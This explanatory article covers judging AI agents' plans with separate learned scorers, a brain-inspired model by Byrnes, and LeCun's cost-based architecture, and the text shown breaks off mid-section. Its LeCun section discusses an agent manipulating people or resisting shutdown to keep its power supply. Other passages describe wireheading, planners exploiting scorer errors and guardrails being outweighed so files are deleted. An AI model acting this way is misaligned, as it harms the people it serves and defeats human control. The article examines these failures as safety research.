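# Judging an AI agent's plans with separate learned scoring models

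## What does it mean to judge an agent's plans with several learned scores?

A planning agent is a program that works out what several courses of action would lead to before it commits to one. Game-playing programs do this, as do some robots and some language-model agents that browse the web or run commands on a computer. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent considers before acting, and it can take the form of text, motor commands or steps in an internal model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that an agent plans: it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does.

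An agent needs a way to measure how good a plan is. Outside games with a fixed scoring rule, people can rarely write that measure down, so developers train a model to supply it. Often one model gives each plan a single score. Developers can instead train several models, each to score plans on one criterion, such as helpfulness or safety, and use all the scores to pick a plan. Whether anyone can safely rely on such a set of scores is far from settled.

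### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an agent must free space on a server that several people share. Its planner, the part that proposes candidate plans and searches among them, produces four:

- Plan A deletes files that nobody has touched for a year.
- Plan B compresses and archives logs.
- Plan C asks the owners of the files and waits for answers.
- Plan D moves large old files to slower storage.

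The quality of the list of candidate plans matters because the scores can only select from it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested this in a simulated maze. At each of 300 saved positions, they gave the same fixed prediction model eight candidate action sequences, then ran all eight to see what really happened. When the candidates were copied from recordings that began in similar positions, the model's ranking agreed fairly well with the real results (a rank correlation of 0.41). When the candidates came from a generator that also took the goal into account, the correlation fell to 0.28, but the selected action ended up nearer the goal, with an average error of 23.0 against 30.1, because the candidates themselves were better. The list also doesn't have to be long. In robot experiments that *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes, a planner working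 alone scored hundreds of candidates at every step, but when a trained robot controller proposed the candidates, success peaked at sixteen candidates.

Next the agent predicts what each plan would do, using a world model, which is a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. For agents that work through text, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state, such as a new webpage, terminal output or a user's reply. For Plan B, the description might include the space gained and a monitoring page that can no longer open last month's logs.

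A wrong prediction makes every later step that depends on it unreliable. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests language models as world models for Diplomacy, a board game in which all players' orders take effect at once. When the model did not have the other players' orders, it overestimated how well plans would do in the real game, and choosing the best of several candidates barely improved the agent's results. When it had everyone's orders, considering more candidates did improve them. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale on a shared server, where a world model will predict that Plan A is harmless if it has no information about the audit for which a colleague needs last year's files.

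The scores below are invented. Higher is better in every column, so a high "low impact" score means the plan disturbs little beyond the task.

| Plan | Helpfulness | Safety | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete files untouched for a year | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B: compress and archive logs | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C: ask the owners and wait | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D: move large old files to slower storage | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

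A combination rule turns the twelve numbers into one choice, and different sensible rules can lead to different plans. Finally, the agent acts, though it need not carry out the whole plan. *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for groups of agents, simulates complete action sequences but executes only the first action of the chosen one, observes the result, and plans again, so prediction errors have less chance to accumulate. Replanning helps less when an action can't be undone. An agent can archive one folder of logs and then reconsider, but if Plan A starts by deleting the wrong folder and no backup exists, replanning won't recover the files.

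Language-model agents already run a simpler version of this loop. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), an agent lists several candidate actions, a world model predicts one observation for each, and the agent's own language model rates each predicted observation from 1 to 10. The agent executes the action with the highest rating. If the world model fails to produce a usable prediction for any candidate, the agent takes the action it had ranked first. The scale runs from active regression to excellent progress or success, so it measures only progress toward the goal, and Plan A would probably score very well on it.

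### Scorers, reward models and value functions

A scorer is a trained model that takes a plan, or the predicted outcome of a plan, and returns a rating on one criterion. The literature also uses the words critic, judge, grader, verifier and cost module. (A cost is a score turned upside down, and the agent picks the lowest.)

A reward model is a scorer that learns from human or AI judgements. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual recipe. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then adjusts the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ so that they predict such choices:

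$$P(\text{annotator prefers answer 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If the first answer scores one point higher, there is a 73 per cent chance that the annotator prefers it. Adding ten points to both scores does not change that probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. So the scale has no natural zero, and two reward models with different training data do not share a unit. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, count this among the main obstacles to combining reward models. Somebody has to put real scores on a common scale before 0.80 for safety can be compared with 0.80 for helpfulness, a step the server table leaves out.

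A value function estimates the total future reward that a state or an action will bring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value of a state $s$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s],$$

the average return $G_t$, meaning the reward from time $t$ onward, for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. A policy is a rule or model that maps situations to actions. The same state can therefore have a high value under a careful policy and a low one under a careless policy.

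Planners need value functions because they can only simulate so many steps. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes how the pieces fit together. For a plan of $H$ simulated steps, the planner adds up the predicted rewards $\hat r_k$ and then adds the estimated value of the state $\hat s_H$ in which the simulation stops:

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{k}\,\hat r_k + \gamma^{H}\,\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

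The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. In the server example, the rewards might cover the gigabytes freed this afternoon. The value estimate then has to cover everything that happens later, such as a colleague discovering in March that her data is gone.

The rule for combining the scores is separate from the models that produce them, and it is often very simple. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a weighted sum. A verifier returns yes or no for each criterion, bad behaviours carry negative weights, and dividing the sum by the total positive weight gives a perfect answer a score of 1. Lifshitz and colleagues use voting, where each verifier returns True or False and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Voting avoids the problem of mismatched scales, but it loses information because a mild reservation and a certain disaster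 both count as one missing vote.

### Scoring in training and scoring at decision time

Developers can use the same scorer during training and at decision time. During training, the score serves as a reward, and the agent's parameters shift toward behaviour that scores well. At decision time, the parameters stay fixed, and the score determines which of several plans is chosen. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes decision-time planning, which directly improves what the agent does while it interacts with the world, from background planning, which improves the agent itself between interactions.

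The simplest decision-time method for language models is best-of-N. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model in this role as a reranker rather than a training objective. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) places best-of-N in a wider family of methods that includes planning and search. These methods leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model only at decision time.

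Judging plans means scoring options at decision time, but much of what researchers know about scorers comes from using them in training, and only part of it carries over. Malik and colleagues tested both uses. They first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and found that accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the benchmark predicted those results poorly. Decent and good reward models gave similar outcomes, and some of the top-scoring ones gave bad outcomes because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. So a study of how accurately a scorer ranks options is relevant to decision-time use, whereas a disappointing training run may only reflect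 a mismatch between two models. The best-of-16 result is still limited evidence about plans, because the reward models judged finished answers rather than outcomes predicted by a world model.

A score used to choose between plans has to distinguish between options for the same task, and ordinary accuracy figures can hide a failure to do this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the prompts, its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing by the ratings captured 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad, which doesn't help in choosing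 between them. GPT-5 also used only about twenty distinct values and gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers. In a two-answer test, asking it which answer was better captured 61 per cent of the possible gain, against 21 per cent for separate ratings of the same pairs, although Landesberg found less consistent gains with four answers and a limited budget.

A safety scorer for the server agent could fail in this way. It might distinguish server clean-ups from harmless calendar entries almost perfectly, and so do well in a general test, but still give Plans A and D the same score.

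### Choices in the design

A scorer can judge the plan itself, its predicted outcome, or the internal representation that a world model computes. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a judge that evaluates plans directly, using three proposed actions and the history so far but no forecast. *How To Train Your World Model* rates predicted outcomes from 1 to 10. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a critic scores the final internal state of a simulated plan against a goal. Scoring internal states avoids having to turn them into words or pictures, but a person checking why Plan A scored 0.55 for safety has only a list of numbers to inspect.

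Each scorer can be its own network, or all of them can be heads, which are small output layers on top of one shared network. Heads take less compute to run, but they share mistakes. If the shared network misclassifies a folder of medical records as temporary files, the safety score and the impact score will probably both be too high. Scores from separate prompts to one language model can share mistakes in much the same way.

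Developers must also decide whether to freeze the scorers after training. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* freezes both the world model and the value function while the planner learns. Li and colleagues describe web agents whose world model continues to learn alongside the agent, and scorers could do the same. A frozen scorer is easier to test because it doesn't change after it passes. But it will not adjust when the agent starts to propose plans unlike those in the scorer's training examples, and the planner can find plans among these that the scorer mistakenly rates too highly.

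### Several criteria, or several copies

A system with five scorers may have five criteria or only one. Lifshitz and colleagues distinguish their approach from reward model ensembles, whose members start from the same initial model and train on the same data, with only the random seed changed. These members tend to disagree where the training data was sparse, which helps identify uncertain scores, but they all share the same criterion. Five copies of the helpfulness scorer would still rank Plan A first, with more confidence than before.

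Their own verifiers each check a different aspect of an answer, and combining them improved some results but not all. On competition mathematics with 16 candidates, voting among verifiers raised Gemini-1.5-Flash to 66.0 per cent, against 61.7 per cent with a single reward model. With GPT-4o, the reward model did better, at 80.7 per cent against 76.3. All of these verifiers were meant to help find a correct answer, so the results are little guide to criteria that conflict, as helpfulness and safety do on the server. In one of their examples, a verifier for unit conversions passed a wrong solution because the problem contained no units, which shows that a narrow scorer's approval means only that it found no errors of the kind it checks for.

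*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) tested an early language-model planner in which separate instances of GPT-4 had different jobs, such as proposing moves, checking them against the rules, predicting the next state and estimating its value. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, this planner clearly beat a debate among instances that all had the same job. The specialists divided the work of planning rather than the criteria for a good plan, so the result supports specialisation in general more than it supports separate scores.

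### What separate scores are supposed to bring

One hope is that separate scores make labeling easier, since deciding whether a plan endangers anyone's data is simpler than weighing that danger against the convenience of free space. Another is that they make trade-offs visible. The table shows that Plan A gains helpfulness by giving up safety, which a single total would hide. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) applies separate safety and helpfulness evaluators to the same agent's actions to measure how much of one the agent gives up for the other.

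Separate scorers should also let developers retrain one, such as the safety scorer, without changing the rest. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*. They replaced one general judge of agent behaviour with several specialised judges, covering areas such as plan quality, tool use and logical consistency. Together, the specialised judges found 95.0 per cent of the errors that human experts had marked, while the single judge found at most 54.8 per cent. Rewriting only the plan-quality judge's prompt raised its share of errors found from 52.4 to 76.2 per cent. These percentages do not count false alarms, which a larger set of judges has more chances to raise. The judges were also prompted language models, and they reviewed finished runs rather than choosing plans.

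Finally, a separate safety score could veto a plan, however helpful the plan looks. The rule-checking module of Mondal and colleagues sent illegal puzzle moves back for another try, and the system proposed no illegal move even on puzzles larger than any in its examples. But the Tower of Hanoi has exact rules, while a safety scorer returns only an estimate. Somebody has to decide how low a score must be for the veto to apply, and that decision determines whether Plan A, at 0.55, is ruled out.

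## What does the brain suggest about judging plans with many predictors?

Brains also have to judge plans against several needs at once, because a single decision can affect an animal's energy, salt balance, risk of injury and chance of mating. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed that many learned predictors rate each plan and a mostly innate system then reaches a verdict. He details this account in a series of essays that includes *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, and he revised the main parts in January 2026. He presents it as his own view and does not claim that neuroscientists agree on it.

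### From a thought to a verdict

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, which does, includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome largely fixes, such as the one that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape overhead. The genome can't connect such a circuit directly to a concept like debt or soy sauce, because it can't specify which neurons will represent that concept.

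Most human plans are made of learned concepts, so the innate circuits need some way to respond to them. Byrnes describes a loop:

1. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought. This may be a plan, a memory or a passing idea, as long as it fits what the person senses and understands at that moment.
2. The Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, respond to the thought. Each predicts a different signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them predicts valence, which is how good or bad the thought is overall.
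3. These predictions form a scorecard with the same entries for every thought, so innate circuits can use it whatever the thought is about.
4. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and the like, and sets the actual valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can control behaviour. If the valence is negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another.
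5. The Steering Subsystem sends correcting signals back, which train the assessors to predict better and the generator to produce thoughts with higher valence.

In the terms used for artificial agents, the Thought Generator is both a planner and a world model, and the assessors are scorers. The Steering Subsystem contains the rule for combining the scores and supplies the signals that train the scorers.

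This system mostly compares plans in sequence, unlike an agent that scores a list of candidates side by side. Byrnes imagines a fish that is swimming left to its cave when it thinks of turning right to a reef. The new thought replaces the first plan, but if it has lower valence, the first plan returns and the fish keeps swimming to its cave. He argues that the brain can't hold both plans fully at once because they would need different activity patterns in the same neurons.

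### Learning to want a cake

Byrnes's main example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. Before his first bite, his assessors predicted only a mild reaction. The taste then reached both the cortex and the brainstem, where innate circuits produced a much stronger reaction, with salivation, hormones and high valence. The Steering Subsystem sent corrections to the assessors, which from then on predicted the strong reaction whenever the concept of eating this cake became active in his world model. A learned predictor now links the idea of prinsesstårta to innate responses, even though the genome contains nothing about the cake.

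Two years later, an idle thought about the cake has slightly positive valence. Thinking of a way to get one has higher valence, and deciding to order one has higher valence still, because idle thoughts have often led to plans, and plans to eating. Thoughts with higher valence displace those with lower valence, so the person goes from thinking about cake to phoning the bakery. Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this step.

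One reader objected that a vivid daydream about cake should activate the concept of eating cake more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, even though looking for the machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell workable plans from fantasies, so the cortex must contain signals that distinguish them, and that the valence assessor learns to use these signals. But he doesn't identify them, and without them the assessor would reward pleasant imagining about as much as effective planning.

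If the person feels nauseous while ordering the cake for next week, the plan still activates a predictor for eating. The Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with its own information about the nausea and lowers the plan's valence. The person may still order the cake if the plan's predicted overall value outweighs this effect. Because the combination rule takes the state of the body into account, the same scorecard can lead to different verdicts on different days.

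### How a predictor learns from late corrections

The consequences of a plan often arrive long after the decision. Byrnes starts from a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to predict a signal, say, 0.3 seconds ahead. He turns it into a long-term predictor by using its own output as its training signal most of the time.

Take a circuit that controls digestive enzymes. Let $y_t$ be its output at time $t$, and $s_t$ the training signal that the Steering Subsystem returns. In symbols, Byrnes's circuit works like this:

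$$s_t = \begin{cases} R_t & \text{in override mode} \\ y_t & \text{in defer-to-predictor mode} \end{cases}$$

Training moves $y_t$ toward $s_{t+0.3}$. When the Steering Subsystem has direct evidence, it overrides the predictor. $R_t$ is high if food is in the mouth and there are too few enzymes, and low if the body has been producing enzymes for a long time and no food has come. At other times, the Steering Subsystem returns the predictor's own output.

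In defer mode, the predictor's output equals its target as long as nothing changes, so it learns nothing. If the person boards a bus to a restaurant and the output rises, the new output becomes the target for the output just before it. The predictor gradually learns to associate earlier cues with the eventual meal. After enough experience, the circuit predicts the next override, even one that is many minutes away.

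Textbook methods of this kind, known as temporal-difference learning, can pass information back only one time step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds a step, someone would need to take roughly ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that concepts last longer than time steps. The concept "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus and at the first bite, so a single correction at the first bite can change the prediction made on the bus.

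A textbook value function estimates the sum of future rewards, whereas Byrnes's valence predictor estimates the next override. He points out that people don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20, although a sum would normally count it that way. He allows that the brain may do something between summing future rewards and predicting the next override.

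Predictors trained mostly on their own outputs can stay wrong for a long time. Byrnes retells a story from the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified on top of a tall ladder for about fifteen minutes before his fear suddenly vanished. In Byrnes's interpretation, the fear predictors kept producing the same output and the brainstem kept accepting it, so nothing changed. Then an innate circuit overrode them and calmed the body, and the resulting error signal retrained them. The anecdote fits this model but can't confirm it, since it would also fit other accounts of how fear fades.

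### Why there is still one verdict

Someone who is both hungry and exhausted can't eat and nap at the same time. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to make decisions with foresight is to convert all such considerations into one number for overall goodness, called valence. The assessors make separate predictions, but valence determines whether a thought persists or gives way to another.

For this reason, Byrnes warns against treating parts of the brain as rival agents with their own values. A salivation predictor forecasts salivation and has no goal of its own. The Steering Subsystem has no explicit goals for the future either, because it doesn't understand the world. In a hunger striker, he traces both the wish to eat and the wish to fight for freedom to innate drives that feed into the same verdict. Similarly, he treats "I'll go to the gym so that I can get fit" as one thought, whose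 valence is affected by both the unpleasant effort and the attractive result.

Byrnes also thinks that rodents rely on the valence prediction alone for decisions whose consequences are more than a few seconds away, and that in humans the other predictors play a smaller part. This fits his account of the anatomy, which assigns most of the extended striatum, a group of regions beneath the cortex, to valence and a few similar functions, and a smaller portion to the dozens or hundreds of predictors for bodily reactions. Most of his predictors therefore prepare the body for what is coming, which makes them a poor precedent for a panel of scorers with equal influence over what an agent should do.

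### Does neuroscience support the picture?

Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof. He cites, among other evidence, Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who found that two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins became active in different circumstances and connected to different targets. Separate, genetically specified predictors might look like this, but two groups are far fewer than hundreds. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain into learning and steering, but its author already held a similar view, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

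Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain computes a single overall value. Economists had long argued that people choose between unlike rewards as if comparing them on one scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The Root of All Value*, pooled thirteen brain-imaging studies to look for that scale. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, followed the subjective value of different kinds of reward, and they concluded that this region represents value in a common currency.

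Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, challenge that conclusion. They accept that many neurons become more or less active as value changes, but argue that this doesn't show that the brain stores a value and uses it to choose. A person can choose by a rule of thumb, such as comparing two meals only on price. An animal can also learn which action to take in a situation without learning what each action is worth. Either process could produce consistent choices that an economist would describe with values, even if no neuron represented those values.

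The dispute matters for Byrnes because his loop needs a valence signal that determines whether the brain keeps a thought. The imaging results support him only indirectly, because activity in the cortex may reflect a learned estimate of value, while he thinks the final evaluation happens in the brainstem and hypothalamus. If Hayden and Niv are right, the need to act on one plan at a time doesn't prove that the brain gives each plan a single score, since a learned habit can also determine which plan is chosen.

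Research on dopamine tests another part of Byrnes's model, which requires many separate correcting signals, one for each kind of prediction. On the classic account, dopamine neurons all send the same signal, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Byrnes once cited recordings of varied dopamine responses by Engelhard and colleagues (2019) as support, but retracted that claim after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that the recordings had another explanation. Daw and colleagues give such an explanation in *A Feature-Specific Prediction Error Model Explains Dopaminergic Heterogeneity* (2024). In their model, dopamine neurons differ because each receives information about different features of a situation, but all help predict the same reward. An artificial agent with this design would have many specialised inputs but would still judge plans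 by a single criterion.

*Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal* (Greenstreet et al., 2025) gives stronger evidence for different teaching signals. Mice learned to respond to sounds while the researchers measured and manipulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum. The signal there reflected the difference between the movement a mouse made and the movement it was expected to make, regardless of reward. It strengthened repeated links between sounds and actions, but could not support learning from reward without the ordinary reward signal. The study shows that the brain has at least two kinds of dopamine correction, but not that it has separate corrections for goals such as warmth, salt or safety, which Byrnes's larger set of assessors would need.

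### A simulated creature with several needs

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) compared two designs for simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables close to their ideal levels. One was a single learner that received one combined measure of success. The other was a modular agent with a subagent for each variable, which learned how useful each action was for controlling that variable alone. The modular agent added up the subagents' estimates and took the action with the highest total.

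The modular agents kept their variables in balance better than the single learner. They also coped better when the environment changed, and the advantage held up as the number of conflicting needs grew. They explored without the random actions that programmers usually have to add. *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations* (2019) had already suggested that this happens because an agent pursuing one objective is usually exploring from the standpoint of all the others. For example, a thirsty creature walking to water may pass food it wasn't looking for.

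The reward formula helps to explain why one combined score can be harder to learn. In the framework of Keramati and Gutkin (2014), which this work extends, the drive $D$ measures how far the body is from its ideal state:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its ideal level, and the exponents $n$ and $m$ set how strongly large shortfalls count. The reward is the reduction in the drive $D$. Suppose $n = m = 2$, food is 4 units too low and water is 3 units too low. The drive is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$. A meal that fully restores the food level lowers the drive to 3, for a reward of 2. If water had been at its ideal level, the same meal would have lowered the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. A food subagent with its own drive gets a reward of 4 in both cases, whereas a learner that receives only the total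 has to learn how the water level changes the reward for the same meal.

Separate learners can also misjudge the future. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, cites a method by Russell and Zimdars (2003) in which subagents report values and an arbitrator adds them up. Russell and Zimdars showed that the sum can lead to poor choices if each subagent learns by ordinary Q-learning, because each one then values an action as though it alone would control everything afterwards. They avoided the problem by having each subagent learn the value of what the whole agent goes on to do. A helpfulness scorer on the shared server could make the same mistake, rating the first step of a risky clean-up highly as though the later steps would go ahead, when the safety scorer will block them.

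Dulberg and colleagues tested their agents in small simulated worlds, and the agents learned the values of actions instead of predicting and judging whole plans. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their subagents as learning independent needs and competing only when the agent selects an action. The programmers defined every need, its ideal level and its reward, and the simulation measured all of them without error. The experiment therefore supports dividing up the learning when good training signals already exist. It did not include anything like a safety scorer that learns from incomplete or mistaken judgements.

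### What engineers can and cannot borrow

Byrnes does argue for one separation in an artificial agent, between the training signals for the planner, which proposes plans, and those for the assessors, which judge them. If the planner's learning rule could also adjust the assessors, the easiest way to get a high score would be to make the assessors rate everything highly, a failure called wireheading. In his account, evolution guards against this in the brain by training the assessors only on signals from the Steering Subsystem. The protection is partial, since people can still make themselves cry by imagining kittens in the cold rain.

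Keeping the training separate does not settle what the signals should reward. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand the world and plan competently but seem to lack some of the innate social drives behind guilt and compassion. On his account, a brain can have a generator, assessors and steering circuits and still produce plans that harm other people. He makes a related criticism of Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for AI, which also pairs innate costs with a learned critic. Even an intact loop has no general protection against being altered. If a person thinks of surgically operating on their own Steering Subsystem, the assessors reduce that thought to a scorecard like any other, and the verdict can be positive.

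Engineers could in principle choose whatever innate signals they liked, including a drive to do what a human supervisor wants. Byrnes includes that drive among the possibilities but says no one knows how to implement it. The announcement *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* therefore lists reward function design among the priorities for research. The enzyme predictor learns from a reliable event, because food either reaches the mouth or it doesn't. A safety predictor for the server agent would need an equally reliable signal that a plan had done harm. The agent may never receive that signal if a colleague discovers in March that her data is gone.

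## Would separate critics fix the safety problem in Yann LeCun's proposed architecture?

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Yann LeCun sketches an agent that plans by minimising a cost. He wants the agent's signals of harm to be built in and never change. He has since claimed that such agents would be safe by design. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write the cost. Roman Leventov, another writer on AI safety, then proposed to fix the design by adding a monitor and many separate critics.

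### The modules and the cost

LeCun's agent has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module scores each state by the agent's discomfort, so lower is better. Short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

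To plan, the agent adds up the costs of all the predicted states, changes the proposed actions to lower the total, and repeats. It then carries out the first action or the first few, and plans again. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. It can therefore lower a plan's cost step by step, whereas the server agent could only pick from a list of four.

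The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic. LeCun builds each from several submodules and adds them up:

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is a built-in drive, such as avoiding damage or seeking human company, and each $TC_j$ is a trainable critic. The architecture therefore already allows separate critics, and whether they fix the safety problem depends on what they learn.

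LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift toward bad behaviour. But the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. A fixed drive with a weight near zero has almost no influence on a plan, so fixing the drives does not by itself prevent the drift. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the proposal, lists how to build and train the configurator and exactly how to train the critic among the unsolved problems.

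The position paper offers a simple recipe for the critic. Memory supplies a past state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time $\delta$ later, and training reduces the error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2.$$

If a robot's battery ran out ten minutes after it left its charger, its critic would learn to assign a high cost to leaving the charger. A critic trained this way can predict only the discomforts that engineers wrote into the intrinsic cost.

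Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, suggest that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Under the simple recipe, norms could influence the critic only through something the intrinsic cost already registers, such as praise. LeCun also mentions that the agent could observe expert teachers and infer the objective they seem to pursue. A critic that learned this way could contain values that no engineer had written down, but it would depend on how well the agent interpreted its teachers.

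### Guardrails as part of the objective

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, separates the agent's task from its safety rules. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are fixed terms meant to ensure safety, and they apply to every predicted state along the way. With $G_i$ for the guardrail costs, the planner solves

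$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i G_i(s_t).$$

On the shared server, a guardrail could penalise any state in which a file has no backup, even if a later step would create one. LeCun also puts guardrails at every level of a long plan. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, they would apply both to the choice between taxi and train and to the detailed movements needed to reach the street. When the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the agent can plan for the average outcome or the worst one.

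LeCun says such systems, unlike language models, are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He argues that if each word a language model writes has a probability $e$ of making the answer wrong, an answer of $n$ words stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of one per cent, a hundred-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, so it is a weak argument against systems that check and revise their work. His more persuasive point is that a planner with guardrails evaluates the predicted consequences of each new plan before acting, whereas fine-tuning only changes how a model tends to respond.

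How much protection this gives depends on the weights, because the costs are added together and a plan that is useful enough can make up for a high guardrail cost. In the invented server example, we can use one minus helpfulness as the task cost and one minus safety as the only guardrail cost. With equal weights, the agent chooses Plan D, which has a total of 0.48 against 0.50 for Plan A. If the guardrail cost counts half as much, the agent chooses Plan A, with 0.275 against 0.34, and deletes the files.

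The architecture also lets the agent bypass its guardrails. Because planning is slow, LeCun lets the agent train a fast policy to imitate the results of its planning. The policy then selects actions without using the world model or the cost module. If the plans were safe, the policy's actions will probably be safe too in familiar situations, but this safety comes from training, and LeCun objects to relying on training for safety in language models.

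He has kept to the general idea since then. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he again contrasted safety by design with fine-tuning. He later left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines That Understand the World*). A company statement reposted by Conffab describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In mathematics, "subject to" usually introduces limits that no acceptable plan may break, which would be stricter than a sum, but the company may not have meant the phrase in that technical sense.

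In a lecture, LeCun warned that it might be dangerous to act without being able to predict the consequences (Brown University, 2026). In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes intelligence as search combined with a component that checks whether a proposed solution is good. He expects people to remain in charge of AI systems that outperform them on individual problems. The interview doesn't discuss guardrails, and its examples of checks, such as whether a path between cities is the shortest, are much easier to define than harm.

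### Byrnes on the drives that should make the agent kind

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem. He argues that everything depends on the content of the intrinsic cost, which LeCun covers in a few brief passages.

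Some of the drives in those passages work against human control. If a robot dislikes having an empty battery and expects that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to manipulate them or secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Removing these drives would not be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn, and even an agent that wants to design a better solar cell has a reason to avoid being switched off. Byrnes argues that people can't rely on treating the robot well either, since a sociopath doesn't become kind by being treated kindly.

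LeCun wants to balance these drives with social ones. The robot would feel good when it is with people, when people praise it and when it perceives joy nearby, and it would find human pain unpleasant. Byrnes has to guess how an engineer would implement this, and says so. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- whether the robot is interacting with humans
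- whether nearby humans are experiencing joy
- whether it is in human company
- whether a human is praising it
- whether a human is in pain

Each frame gets one score, a weighted average in which pain counts as negative. An engineer trains a network to predict this score from any frame, freezes the network and places it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model.

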